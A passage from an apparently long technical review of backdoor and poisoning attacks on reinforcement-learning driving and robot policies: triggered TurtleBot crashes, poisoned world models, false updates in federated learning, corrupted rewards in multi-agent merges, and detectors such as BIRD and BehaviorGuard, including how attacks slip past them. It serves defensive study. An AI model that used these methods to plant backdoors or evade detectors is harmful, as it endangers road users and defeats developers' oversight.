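The team then ran the poisoned policy on a real TurtleBot, with a foam plus sign hanging from the ceiling as the trigger. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this made little difference. In the recorded runs without the trigger, the robot crossed safely whether another robot went straight or turned, though it waited several seconds first when the other robot turned. With the plus sign in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. Speed recordings from two runs show the same change, with the triggered robot accelerating forward and almost never turning.

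In the waiter task, a larger robot normally carried a ball on a plate to a table. When it saw the plus sign, it swung left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The team believes these are the first RL backdoors to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. The physical trials show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, but the team gives no success rate for them, so we don't know how reliably this happens.

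The TurtleBot test was much simpler than driving on a road. The robot met one other vehicle, which followed a program and didn't react to it, in a walled space that the simulator copied almost exactly. For the attack to work on a road car, the driving policy would have to recognise the trigger among many moving vehicles, through sensors that the simulator imitates less well. Some developers also add a separate safety layer, like the one PlusAI describes, which might block a command for sudden acceleration before it reaches the motor.

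The trigger was also an object. A tampered traffic simulator controls the background cars, so it could in principle use a manoeuvre instead, but the proofs require that triggered observations never occur in normal driving. If ordinary traffic sometimes formed the trigger pattern, the simulator would have to intervene then too, or the learner would sometimes crash after applying full throttle.

Training many vehicles at once would make the attack harder in another way. A dazed car swerves at random, and in self-play every car near it is also learning. Its swerving would become part of their training experience and cause more collisions, which could make the tampering easier to spot or the final policy more cautious. The experiments had only one learner, so they don't test this.

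### When the simulator has learned its rules

A world model can pass on poison without any hidden routine. In its simplest form, training adjusts the model P̂ to minimise

Σ ‖s′ − P̂(s, a)‖²

over recorded states s, actions a and next states s′. The policy then looks for the actions with the highest return in the futures that P̂ predicts. If the recorded next states are false, the model learns false consequences, and the policy learns to act on them.

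Suppose the follower yields in 90 of every 100 recorded merges. If a model predicts these outcomes correctly, the merging car trained with it learns to wait, because merging immediately gives a higher expected reward only if the follower yields more than about 96% of the time. If an attacker edits seven of every ten refusals so that the follower appears to yield, the model predicts yielding 97% of the time. The car then learns to merge immediately, although the developer's reward is correct and the policy was never trained on an altered recording.

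Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, point out that one poisoned world model can generate many poisoned training drives. In offline RL, the attacker's share of the data is fixed once the log is complete, whereas a poisoned world model can keep producing new examples of the same false rule for as long as the developer trains on it.

Three papers from June 2026 tested parts of this route: *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng), *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng), and *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues). They differ in whether anything acted on the false predictions. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next, as they do on a road. An open-loop test only scores the policy's predictions on recorded scenes.

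| Paper | What the attacker alters | Share altered in the main tests | Test of the resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | Video clips for fine-tuning a driving model | 2.5% or 5% of clips | Open loop: predicted paths only |
| Hu and colleagues | Recorded outcomes for fine-tuning a control model | 10% of transitions | Closed loop, in simulated control tasks |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Frames from which a finished model starts predicting | 5% of starting states | Closed loop, in a simple navigation task |

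Only the first concerns driving, and it didn't let a policy drive.

### A rider who disappears

Shuai and colleagues attacked VaViM, an open-source model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the scene to predict the car's path. VaVAM learns by imitating recorded drivers, so the experiment involves no reinforcement learning.

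The team fine-tuned VaViM on short front-camera clips from nuScenes, each with four frames to observe and four to predict. In the poisoned clips, they edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the rider vanishes halfway through. Because the frames that the model learns to predict are genuine, a reviewer who looked only at them would find nothing wrong.

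VaVAM then learned from unaltered driving paths, using the fine-tuned VaViM. The table shows results when the rider appeared in all four observed frames. A path is unsafe if it continues forward when the car should yield.

| Fine-tuning data | Rider vanishes from all predicted frames | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
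| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

On ordinary scenes, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both image quality and path prediction. This is unlikely to be an effect of the poison and suggests that the training runs differed in some other way.

Similar road users also triggered the backdoor. With 5% poisoning, both failures occurred together for 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles. The clean model's rate for the yellow rider was 12.5%. A developer who tested the model on a varied set of cyclists might notice that too many vanish, even without knowing about the yellow helmet.

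It isn't clear how many scenes these percentages cover. The appendix lists only 14 triggered validation clips for the weaker attack and 28 for the stronger one, and no whole number of successes out of 28 gives 92.5%. The rider was an edited image in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that a real person in a yellow helmet would have the same effect.

Because the test is open loop, it can't show whether the car would have hit the rider. A moving car keeps receiving new frames, and the rider would look larger in them as the car got closer. The model might erase the rider again in every prediction, or the car might brake late. When the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames, the rate for both failures together fell from 86.2% to 64.8%, so the outcome may depend on how long the rider stays in view.

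### Poisoned updates

Hu and colleagues did let their agents act. Their attack, SWAAP, targets a developer who trains a world model on clean data and later updates it with new recordings, as an operator might do with recordings from its fleet. The attack has no trigger and is meant to make the agent perform worse in general.

The main victim was TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by trying out action sequences in its world model. At each step it compares 512 candidate sequences, each three steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one. The team trained it on a million clean transitions and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more. The attacker could change 500 of those 5,000, replacing only the recorded next state, not the action or the reward.

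SWAAP first searches for a world model that stays close to the real dynamics but leads the planner to bad decisions. It then alters the recordings so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model toward this one. A penalty keeps each false outcome about as far from the clean model's prediction as genuine outcomes usually are. In the main tests, the attacker had a copy of the victim's model.

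In the 12 main tasks, which included walking, running and moving objects in simulation, the average return fell by a modest 4% to 25%. In one object-pushing task, random alterations did more harm than SWAAP. The attack can do more harm when it is less well concealed. In a humanoid walking task, altering 10% of the transitions reduced the return from 866 to 521, although results varied widely between episodes. Altering 1% reduced it only to 844.

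More clean data weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the 500 altered transitions were among 25,000 instead of 5,000, the return in the walking task recovered from 521 to 679.

One defence, TRIM, repeatedly discards the training examples that fit a reference model least well. It made the damage worse, lowering the return in the walking task from 521 to 183. The team suspects that the altered transitions looked normal enough to stay in the data while TRIM removed genuine but unusual ones. This matters for driving policies because genuine near misses are also unusual and are among the most useful recordings to keep.

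The team also tried a detector that adds up how far successive outcomes differ from a trusted model's predictions. At the main setting, it did little better than guessing. In the pushing task, it ranked a poisoned trajectory above a clean one 51% of the time. When the attacker made less effort to hide the changes, that figure rose to 86%.

SWAAP also affected DINO-WM, a world model that works from images. With 15% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the success rate on a block-pushing task fell from 92% to 77%. In both systems, the agent uses the world model to plan while it acts, so the results don't show what would happen to a policy that learns inside a poisoned model and then drives without it.

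### Misleading an unaltered model

Rathbun and colleagues tested a poisoning attack that distorts a world model's predictions without changing its weights. The attacker uses a copy of the model to calculate small changes to some frames in robot recordings, then sells the recordings, which still look safe. When a developer uses the altered frames as starting points, the world model gives distorted predictions of what would happen next.

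The attack gives the learner the same incentive as Daze. If the learner takes the target action in an altered frame, the model predicts a normal future. If the learner takes any other action, the predictions become useless for reaching the goal. The learner therefore does best by choosing the target action whenever the altered frame and its trigger object appear.

The team trained PPO policies inside DINO-WM on a task called Single Wall, where an agent must reach a goal in a small space divided by a wall. The attack affected 5% of the starting states. The team then ran the policies in the task's ordinary simulator. They did as well as unpoisoned policies when the trigger was absent, but chose the target action far more often when it was present. In the example shown, the agent ran into a corner instead of reaching the goal. The team describes this as the first RL backdoor planted only through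 a world model's inputs.

A second world model, r2Dreamer, was harder to attack. It kept predicting believable scenes even when the team gave it pure noise as a starting image. To plant a backdoor, the team had to alter a quarter of the starting states and target the part of r2Dreamer that estimates future reward. How well this attack works therefore depends on how the world model is built.

For Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a much larger model from NVIDIA, the team scored only the predictions. The altered frames distorted the predictions less as the chosen action came closer to the target, which is the pattern the attack needs. Training Cosmos used 4,096 specialised processors, so many developers will probably start from a public model like it rather than build their own. An attacker can download the same model, which makes the assumption that the attacker has a copy more plausible.

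### Checking code and checking weights

Developers can read the code of a hand-written simulator, so the Daze paper recommends open-source or in-house simulators, while acknowledging that a reviewer may miss something. Daze's triggers and random commands could be mistaken for domain randomisation, in which developers often add sensor noise and disturb the learner's actions so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and reality. But legitimate disturbances have no reason to depend on how the learner responds to a particular pattern, so a reviewer can look for code that makes them depend on that response.

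A developer can replay the dynamics without the source code by recording each state, command and next state during training, then using an independent vehicle model to calculate where the car should have gone. Under Daze, some cars would receive full throttle and not move for a step, and others would swerve when the policy had told them to brake. If 1% of steps contained triggers, a sample of 300 normal steps would include none only about 5% of the time. The records should come from the real training run, because a tampered simulator could behave properly during a special test. The developer also has to allow for any disturbances added on purpose.

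A world model offers much less to inspect, because its training code can be clean while the false rule is spread across the network's weights. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between physics simulators, which may come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid, and learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise.

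A developer can still compare a world model's predictions with real recordings, but ordinary errors make the results hard to interpret. If a rider vanishes in a hand-written simulator, something is wrong with the code. But even the clean version of the world model VaViM lost the rider in 18.8% of cases, so a single disappearance is not evidence of tampering. The developer would have to show that some kinds of rider vanish much more often than others, which takes many examples of each kind.

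Testing the policy in the same world model won't reveal the problem. A policy that drives straight at the rider gets a perfect score if the model removes the rider before the car arrives. The developer needs a test that doesn't share the model's data, such as a hand-written simulator or a closed track.

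## One corrupted vehicle among many that learn together

A corrupted vehicle can send false updates to a policy that all the vehicles share. Its driving can also change what its neighbours learn, even if the vehicles share no policy or data.

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested false updates on a simulated motorway. Ten honest learners trained a policy that never crashed in the team's tests. When two of the ten sent false updates, the policy's crash rate often exceeded 85%. The team built a filter, SecApp, that kept the policy free of crashes.

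### Ten learners and one shared policy

In federated RL, several learners train one policy without handing over their recordings. Training repeats three steps:

1. A central server sends the current policy to every learner.
2. Each learner drives with that policy and works out a gradient from the rewards it earned. It sends only the gradient to the server.
3. The server combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and updates the policy.

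A single car rarely meets a dangerous situation, so pooling experience helps. But the server doesn't have the driving data behind a gradient, so it can't recalculate the reward or replay the drive, two checks that might expose a false log or a tampered simulator.

The team built their simulator, HighwayDT, by filming a stretch of the I-695 motorway in Baltimore with drones. HighwayDT is a digital twin, meaning its operators keep it consistent with measurements from the real system. It runs SUMO and CARLA together. Each learner drives in its own copy, with different starting positions, noise and manoeuvres.

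In the basic scene, five cars drive in a line and the leader brakes to a stop. The policy controls the three cars in the middle. It takes eight inputs (the gaps ahead and behind, plus the speeds and accelerations of the leading, middle and following cars) and chooses an acceleration between −12 and +3 m/s², which lets it brake harder than an ordinary road car. It does not steer.

The no-collision rate is the share of more than 50,000 test scenes that end without a crash, excluding scenes where a crash was unavoidable. A policy trained by one learner reached 89.46%, and one trained by ten reached 100%. Some of this gain may come from more driving, because ten learners collect about ten times as much experience in each round. In both cases, the server also simulated a few drives of its own to reduce noise in the gradient. Without this step, the single learner reached 73.45% and the group between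 81% and 85%. The team treats 99.95% as the minimum for a policy that is ready to use.

### What two false updates can do

Plain averaging is easy to disrupt. If eight honest learners each report a change of about +1 to a weight and two corrupted learners each report −20, the average is about −3.2, so the server lowers the weight instead of raising it.

More robust rules ignore such extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, and Krum uses the gradient closest to its neighbours. The table shows no-collision rates when two of the ten learners are corrupted.

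| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 14.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FTI | 12.47% | 14.01% | 8.36% | 11.02% | 100% |
| MinSum | 10.29% | 13.77% | 100% | 9.49% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 14.49% | 11.49% | 7.11% | 13.68% | 100% |

The random noise is so large that only plain averaging fails against it. The other attacks are subtler. FTI pushes the policy in a direction the attacker chose and weights the false gradients to avoid detection. MinSum keeps each false gradient about as close to the honest ones as those are to each other. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the server's rule and every honest gradient, and looks for the false gradients that change the result most.

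A false gradient can stay close to the others and still do a lot of damage because the network has about 133,000 weights. Honest gradients differ slightly in every weight, and these differences add up to a large total distance. If the errors are independent and about equal in size, a false gradient could move one chosen weight by about √133,000, or 365, times the typical error and still be no further from the honest gradients than they are from each other.

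The damage in these tests was easy to see. In the main comparison of 12 rules, every no-collision rate was either 100% or below 15%. In one run under the adaptive attack, a car kept accelerating while the car ahead braked hard. Any developer who tested such a policy would reject it, so the attack would waste a training run without causing a crash on the road. The danger is greater if the server sends each new policy straight to cars in use. To reduce that danger, the server could first test every update in a few hundred simulated stops.

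### How SecApp filters the updates

In each round, SecApp first keeps the gradients within a distance ψ of more than half of all the gradients, and picks the one nearest to their mean as the centre. It then measures the distance from this centre to the previous round's combined gradient. The server averages every gradient within λ times that distance of the previous combined gradient.

The main tests set λ to 10. Suppose the previous combined value of a single weight was 1.0. If the centre is now 1.1, SecApp accepts values from 0 to 2, and if the centre is 1.5, it accepts values from −4 to 6. The filter is therefore strict when training is steady and loose when the policy is changing fast. The adaptive attack was designed with knowledge of this rule and still failed, but both checks were needed to stop it. The no-collision rate under this attack fell to 32% without the majority check and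 to 21% with only the majority check.

SecApp kept the rate at 100% with four of the ten learners corrupted. It failed once corrupted learners formed a majority, as any rule that relies on the majority would. In the main tests, it wrongly excluded at most 3.8% of honest learners and accepted at most 2% of corrupted ones.

The team also proves that, with fewer than half the learners corrupted, training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the expected reward. With the theorem's own value for ψ, the bound on the remaining gradient simplifies to

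E‖∇L‖² ≤ A/(T·ξ^⅓) + 576·σ²·V/ξ

Here T is the number of rounds, ξ is the number of drives per learner in each round, and σ is the largest possible error in a gradient from one drive. The quantity A depends on the task and the starting policy, and V grows slowly with the number of learners and drives. Only the first term vanishes as training continues.

With ten learners and the 512 drives per round used in the tests, the second term comes to about 18σ². The theorem therefore allows the remaining gradient to be four times as large as the worst error from a single drive, which is a weak guarantee. Reducing the second term to σ² would take more than 12,000 drives per learner in each round. A stationary point can also be a bad policy, so the theorem does not rule out crashes.

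The simulator evidence is stronger, but it depends on careful tuning. Under the MinSum attack, raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced the no-collision rate from 100% to 22.5%, and lowering λ to 1 reduced it to 15.4%. Raising ψ from 1 to 5 reduced the rate to 34.6%, while lowering ψ to 0.1 caused crashes even without an attack. Of the values tested, only λ = 10 and ψ = 1 withstood every attack, and a developer would have to choose both before knowing which attack to expect.

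The attacker in these tests knows every learner's gradient and recorded drives, as well as the server's rule. This is a demanding test for SecApp, but it may exaggerate the weakness of the simpler rules. Someone who hacks one car would receive the shared policy but wouldn't normally see the other cars' gradients.

Like the TRIM defence for world models, a majority filter might discard rare but valuable experience, such as an accident that only one car encounters. SecApp excluded few honest learners in HighwayDT, where they all practised similar emergency stops. Learners in more varied traffic would probably differ more from one another.

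In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) split the learners into fixed groups, train a separate policy in each, and let the policies vote on every action instead of combining them into one. With ten cars in five pairs, two corrupted cars can spoil at most two policies, leaving at least three clean. For continuous actions such as braking, the method takes a kind of median instead of a vote. They prove that an attack can then shift the action by only a limited amount, provided the number of corrupted learners is less than half the number of groups.

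But each policy learns from only two cars instead of ten, so it may drive worse. The team tested the method on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not on driving. They also found that an attack that changes the combined gradient's direction as much as possible defeats FedPG-BR, an earlier defence for federated RL. SecApp's tests included neither this attack nor the voting method, although Minghong Fang worked on both papers.

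Zhang and colleagues also tried three backdoor attacks. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 82% to 90%, but the no-collision rate was 14% to 27%. If the no-collision rate was measured without the trigger, the backdoors were hardly hidden. SecApp reduced the attack success rate to about 3%, and the ordinary median kept it below 10%. Neither result shows how well these rules would stop a backdoor that leaves normal driving intact.

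A corrupted learner can also do harm without forging its gradient, by altering its own training environment. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma and Rathi (2023) found that this reduced the shared policy's performance on a range of standard simulated tasks. A car that trained in a tampered simulator could have the same effect without its owner knowing. Fang, Wang and Gong leave out such attacks as often impractical, but the attacks seem more plausible for driving, where developers download simulators and traffic.

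The threat is most relevant when different owners pool their learning, or when real cars learn on board. It is less relevant when one developer runs all ten simulators, because none of the learners belongs to an outsider.

### A merge with one false reward

Two cars can also affect each other's learning without sharing updates. Suppose each has its own policy and they meet repeatedly at a merge. In the table, the first number is car 1's reward and the second is car 2's.

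| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Car 1 yields | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If car 2 goes with probability q, car 1 earns 2 − 12q on average by going and q − 1 by yielding, so going is better when q is below 3/13, or about 23%. With honest rewards, one car will usually learn to go and the other to yield, but either could take either role. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither car can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

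Now suppose an attacker adds 11 to the reward that car 1 perceives when both cars go. This changes the perceived reward from −10 to +1, which is still within the normal range of rewards. Going is now better for car 1 whatever car 2 does, with a perceived reward of 1 instead of 0 if car 2 goes and 2 instead of −1 if car 2 yields, so car 1 learns to go.

The attacker doesn't change car 2's rewards, but against a car that always goes, car 2 earns −10 by going and 0 by yielding, so it learns to yield. In Mohammadi and colleagues' work, the attacker had to replace the peer's policy to influence the learner. Here, the attacker needs only one false reward because the peer learns the harmful policy by itself.

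Once the cars have settled, they never both go, so the attacker no longer has to change anything. A developer who checked only recent rewards would find them all correct. The total corruption is 11 times the number of merges in which both cars went during training. If car 2 keeps trying to go in 1% of merges, the corruption averages 0.11 per merge indefinitely. If car 2 experiments less over time, with probability 1/√t in merge number t, the total after a million merges is about 22,000, an average of 0.022 per merge.

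The harm occurs when car 1 meets car 3, which learned to go in a different training run. Both cars go, and each loses 10. Car 3 may have trained on honest rewards, because going is the right choice when the other car yields. Two cars trained on honest rewards can therefore crash in the same way. The attacker decides which car learns to go, and makes it learn this even when yielding would be better.

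If half the cars in traffic go rather than yield at a merge, a learner trained on the true reward will yield and earn −0.5 per merge on average. A learner trained on the false reward will go, because going earns an average of 1.5 under that reward, although its true average is −4. A developer could detect such a policy by testing it with partners from other training runs.

The effect is different when all the cars use one network, as in Gigaflow. If the network's input doesn't distinguish the two cars, it has to use the same policy for both. With honest rewards, it learns to go 23% of the time, so both cars go in about 5% of merges. If one car in each pair receives the false reward, the network learns from an average reward of −4.5 when both go. It then goes 40% of the time, and both cars go in 16% of merges. The honest car drives as dangerously as the corrupted one, but the attacker has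 to keep changing rewards, and a developer should notice three times as many crashes.

### How much corruption is enough

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that false rewards for one learner can mislead a whole group. Their theorem covers strongly monotone games, in which each player chooses a continuous quantity. Let xᵢ be player i's choice, and let vᵢ(x) be how quickly its reward rises as it increases xᵢ. A game is strongly monotone if, for some β > 0 and any two sets of choices x and x′,

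Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)·(vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖²

Roughly, this means that the players' incentives oppose any joint change in their actions, more strongly the larger the change. Such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and learners can reach it even if each sees only its own reward.

The attack changes one player's rewards so that its best choice always appears to be some distance from the true one. At this new choice, the false reward equals the true reward, so the corruption shrinks as the players settle, much as it does in the merge. The honest players adjust to the corrupted one, and the whole group settles on different choices. The proof requires the corrupted player's reward to change smoothly enough, and the shift to be small enough, for the altered game to remain strongly monotone.

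The expected total corruption over T rounds grows no faster than

T^(1 − pα/(p + 1))

where α and p describe how fast the learning algorithm converges. For the fastest algorithm in the paper, α is ¼ and p is 2, so the total grows as T^(5/6). This is sublinear, which means that the average corruption per round falls towards zero. It falls slowly, though, because halving the average takes 64 times as many rounds.

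The team tested the attack on Cournot competition, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With ten firms, each normally settles at 16.4 units. If an attacker makes one firm's best output appear 5 units lower than it is, that firm settles at 7.3 units and the other nine at 17.3 each. In tests with 10, 50 and 100 firms, corrupting one firm always moved the equilibrium, but by less in larger groups. One corrupted car among a hundred might likewise have little effect.

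Less corruption is enough to mislead an algorithm that learns faster. If the algorithm slows from α = 0.25 to α = 0.05, the amount of corruption that guarantees a successful attack rises from T^0.83 to T^0.97. Yao and colleagues also prove that one algorithm can reach the true equilibrium under any sublinear amount of corruption, provided its designer knows how fast the corruption may grow and lowers the learning rate to match.

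With this protection, the guaranteed error can shrink very slowly. Without an attack, the guaranteed squared error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If the designer allows for corruption that grows as T^0.9, halving it takes about 33,000 times as many rounds.

*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) shows that some learners still reach a Nash equilibrium if the total corruption stays finite. This is compatible with the result from Yao and colleagues, who let the total keep growing. But it offers little reassurance in the merge, where a finite amount of corruption can decide which of the two equilibria the cars reach.

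The merge doesn't meet the conditions of Yao and colleagues' theorem because it isn't a strongly monotone game. Such a game has only one equilibrium, and the merge has two in which the cars take fixed roles. A calculation from the definition confirms this. If x and y are the probabilities that cars 1 and 2 go, then v₁ = 3 − 13y and v₂ = 3 − 13x. When the cars swap roles, the sum in the definition is +26, but it must be negative. Junctions, narrow roads and other places where one driver must give way can fail the condition for the same reason. The theorem might fit smoother choices, such as a following distance, but the paper includes no traffic experiment.

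An attack may be easier when there are several equilibria, because the attacker only has to select one. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider can steer players to a chosen equilibrium without knowing at first what they want. The outsider watches them play, sends them signals and pays them according to their actions. The method works for any learners that, on average, eventually do as well as the best fixed action, but it requires influence over all of them.

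### Controlling every learner's feedback

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a more powerful attacker, who sits between all the learners and their environment and can change any reward and replace any action before it takes effect. Even so, they prove that the attacker can't efficiently teach every behaviour by changing only actions, or by changing only rewards if the false rewards must stay within the normal range.

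In the merge, for example, suppose the attacker wants both cars to go every time. A crash already gives the lowest possible reward, −10, so the attacker can't lower the reward for yielding enough to make it look worse than crashing. The attacker must instead raise the reward for every crash, so the total change to the rewards never stops growing.

Liu and Lai therefore combine the two methods. If a learner picks the attacker's target action, the attacker changes nothing. If it picks any other action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports the lowest reward. The learner's choice then affects only its reward, not what happens next, so it learns to choose the target action. For learners whose regret grows sublinearly, the total corruption also grows sublinearly, and the attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithm.

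The combined attack still requires the target behaviour to earn more than the lowest possible reward, so it couldn't teach both cars in a merge to crash into each other with only a little tampering. It could teach one to go and the other to yield. That looks harmless while the two cars are together, but the first car could crash when it meets another car that also goes.

Liu and Lai tested their attacks in a small game with two players, three states and two steps. For one target behaviour, the combined attack needed less manipulation per round as training went on, while the two simpler attacks did not. For another target behaviour, all three attacks worked. In practice, an attacker with this much access would be more like someone tampering with the simulator than like a corrupted vehicle.

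### A backdoored member of a team

In cooperative learning, several agents work towards the same reward. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one agent of a trained team. They froze the other agents' policies, so the attack did not change what those agents had learned. The harm spread later, when the other agents reacted to the backdoored one.

In the video game StarCraft, an enemy unit activated the backdoor by moving in a certain pattern for a few steps. During training, the backdoored agent then earned reward for bringing its teammates closer to failure and for changing what they did next. The attacker measured this change by rewinding the simulator and comparing the teammates' responses to normal and harmful behaviour. The attacker poisoned 2% or 5% of training games, depending on the map.

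In the eight-unit battle, a clean team using the VDN algorithm won 95.6% of games. With one member backdoored, the team won 93.7% when the trigger was absent and 3.1% when it appeared. For a team using a multi-agent version of PPO, the win rates in the same three conditions were 97.5%, 91.6% and 18.4%. In recorded games, the backdoored unit left the fight but stayed in view, and some teammates moved into bad positions. Losing a fighter probably explains part of the drop, especially in the three-unit battle, where two of the three algorithms never won after the trigger appeared.

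The attack also worked in Pursuit, a simple game in which eight agents surround and catch ten others. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) reported a 91.6% success rate for an earlier version in StarCraft. These papers define attack success as the relative fall in the team's winning rate, so their figures aren't comparable with the success rates of driving backdoors.

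Fang, Yan and colleagues suggest connected vehicles as a possible target but did not test any. Most cars on a motorway don't share a reward, although lorries driving in a coordinated platoon might. If one lorry had such a backdoor, replacing its policy should solve the problem, because the others would have learned nothing wrong. In the merge, by contrast, car 2 would still yield after car 1 had gone. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, mentions One4All, an attack closer to the merge that poisons a cooperative team by altering one agent's observations or rewards.

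A team's good record can't rule out a compromised member. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study teams in which unknown members can secretly replace their own planned actions. The replacements happen while the team is operating, so the attack isn't poisoning. The learner sees the planned actions, the rewards and the resulting states, but not the replacements. They construct two cases in which the records are identical and the team earns the best achievable reward. In at least one of them, the learner keeps choosing policies that would do badly if the compromised members acted as harmfully as they could.

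A platoon whose compromised lorry behaves well for 10,000 trips could leave the same record as one with no compromised vehicles. To find out how much harm that lorry could do, a developer has to make each vehicle misbehave in simulation and see how the others respond.

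## Detecting, removing and ruling out planted behaviour

A developer who suspects a backdoor can examine the finished policy, watch it while it drives, or change how it learns from data that may contain poison. Examining or watching the policy may reveal the planted behaviour. Changing the training can guarantee that a limited amount of poison won't alter what the car does, even if nobody finds the poison. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from games.

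### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoored network has to recognise its trigger, so its weights contain information about the trigger. A developer can look for a trigger by searching for a small change to the input that makes the policy fail in almost any state. If the search finds one, the developer can train the policy further with that change present and reward it for behaving normally.

BIRD, a defence presented at NeurIPS 2023, applies this method to RL policies. It uses abnormal rewards to guide the search, then removes the response by fine-tuning, and the developer doesn't have to specify the kind of attack. *BehaviorGuard*, which presents a competing defence, later tested BIRD against BackdooRL, whose triggers are an opponent's actions. In three games, BIRD recovered 76% to 83% of the winning rate lost to the trigger, while ordinary retraining recovered 31% to 70%. When the attacker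 limited the size of the false rewards, BIRD recovered 64% of the lost performance across the test environments, compared with 88% for ordinary attacks.

The search works only if partial triggers have some effect. If half a trigger makes the policy slightly more likely to fail, the search can keep adjusting the pattern in that direction. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) removed these partial effects by joining a normal policy to a harmful one with a simple conditional rule, so that only the full trigger had any effect. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered step as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. The score of PolicyCleanse, the detector designed for BackdooRL, fell from 0.718 to 0.503.

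The near misses in Chen and colleagues' poisoned driving logs may have a similar effect, because positioning only one of the two attacking cars correctly during a search would probably change little. A manoeuvre is also much harder to search for than a patch on a screen, because it involves many inputs over several steps, and most combinations of them describe traffic that could never occur.

The search takes even more effort when one network can run in many configurations. In VillainNet, presented at the security conference ACM CCS in 2025, Georgia Tech researchers hid a backdoor in a single configuration of a perception network, the part of a car's software that interprets its sensors. They estimated that verification would take 66 times the effort.

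### Watching for unusual choices

*BehaviorGuard* doesn't look for the trigger at all. It rests on the idea that a backdoor changes how a policy divides probability among its actions. The defender first records normal runs and works out the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability given to each action k. At each later step t, the drift score is

Dₜ = ½ · Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where pₜ,ₖ is the probability the policy now gives to action k. The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps that have rare drift values. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of normal runs.

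Suppose the merging car's probabilities normally average 0.2 for braking, 0.7 for holding its speed and 0.1 for accelerating, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. If a trigger changes them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at one step, the drift score for that step is 58.5. The score is only 1.5 when every probability is one standard deviation from its mean.

But the score doesn't take the traffic situation into account. If a lorry stops ahead and the car correctly gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the score is 45, so a proper emergency stop would look almost as suspicious as the planted acceleration. This matters more on a motorway, where hard braking is rare and essential, than in a game where the policy uses all its actions regularly.

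The team tested the detector on Atari games with pixel triggers, on BackdooRL's two-player games and on cooperative games. On Atari, its AUROC was above 0.90. In three two-player games, it detected 88% to 92% of triggered games with a false-alarm rate of 1% when it used an extra measure of how abruptly the pattern of drift changes from one step to the next. Without that measure, it detected only 45% to 52%.

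The extra measure helps because opponents make even a clean policy's behaviour vary. Backdoored policies' drift scores were more spread out than those of clean policies on Atari, but less spread out in one of the two-player games. The paper doesn't test a driving task, so it isn't clear which pattern a driving policy would follow. The drift formula also needs a fixed list of actions, whereas many driving policies choose steering and throttle from a continuous range. The paper leaves continuous actions to future work, even though it describes its two-player games as continuous.

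The same software can intervene while the policy runs, replacing about half of the policy's actions with reference actions after five unusual steps in a row. In the two-player games, this restored the winning rate to roughly its normal level. The whole procedure took 35 minutes of computing time, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, which reconstructs the trigger.

This response would be hard to use on a road. With ten decisions a second, the guard would wait half a second before stepping in, and the backdoored car on the ring road crashed about a second after its trigger. In the single-agent version, the reference action also ignores current traffic, because it is the action the policy most often took at the same point in earlier normal runs. Twelve seconds into a drive, that might be to hold speed, even if a lorry has just stopped ahead. A car would need a fallback that responds to the traffic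 around it, such as a separate safety controller.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a step is

Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, evaluates the state and the action together. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is small near the examples the model was trained on and increases with distance from them.

1. The defender records 20,000 episodes in an environment without triggers.
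2. A recurrent network summarises each state and action, along with what came before, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these summaries.
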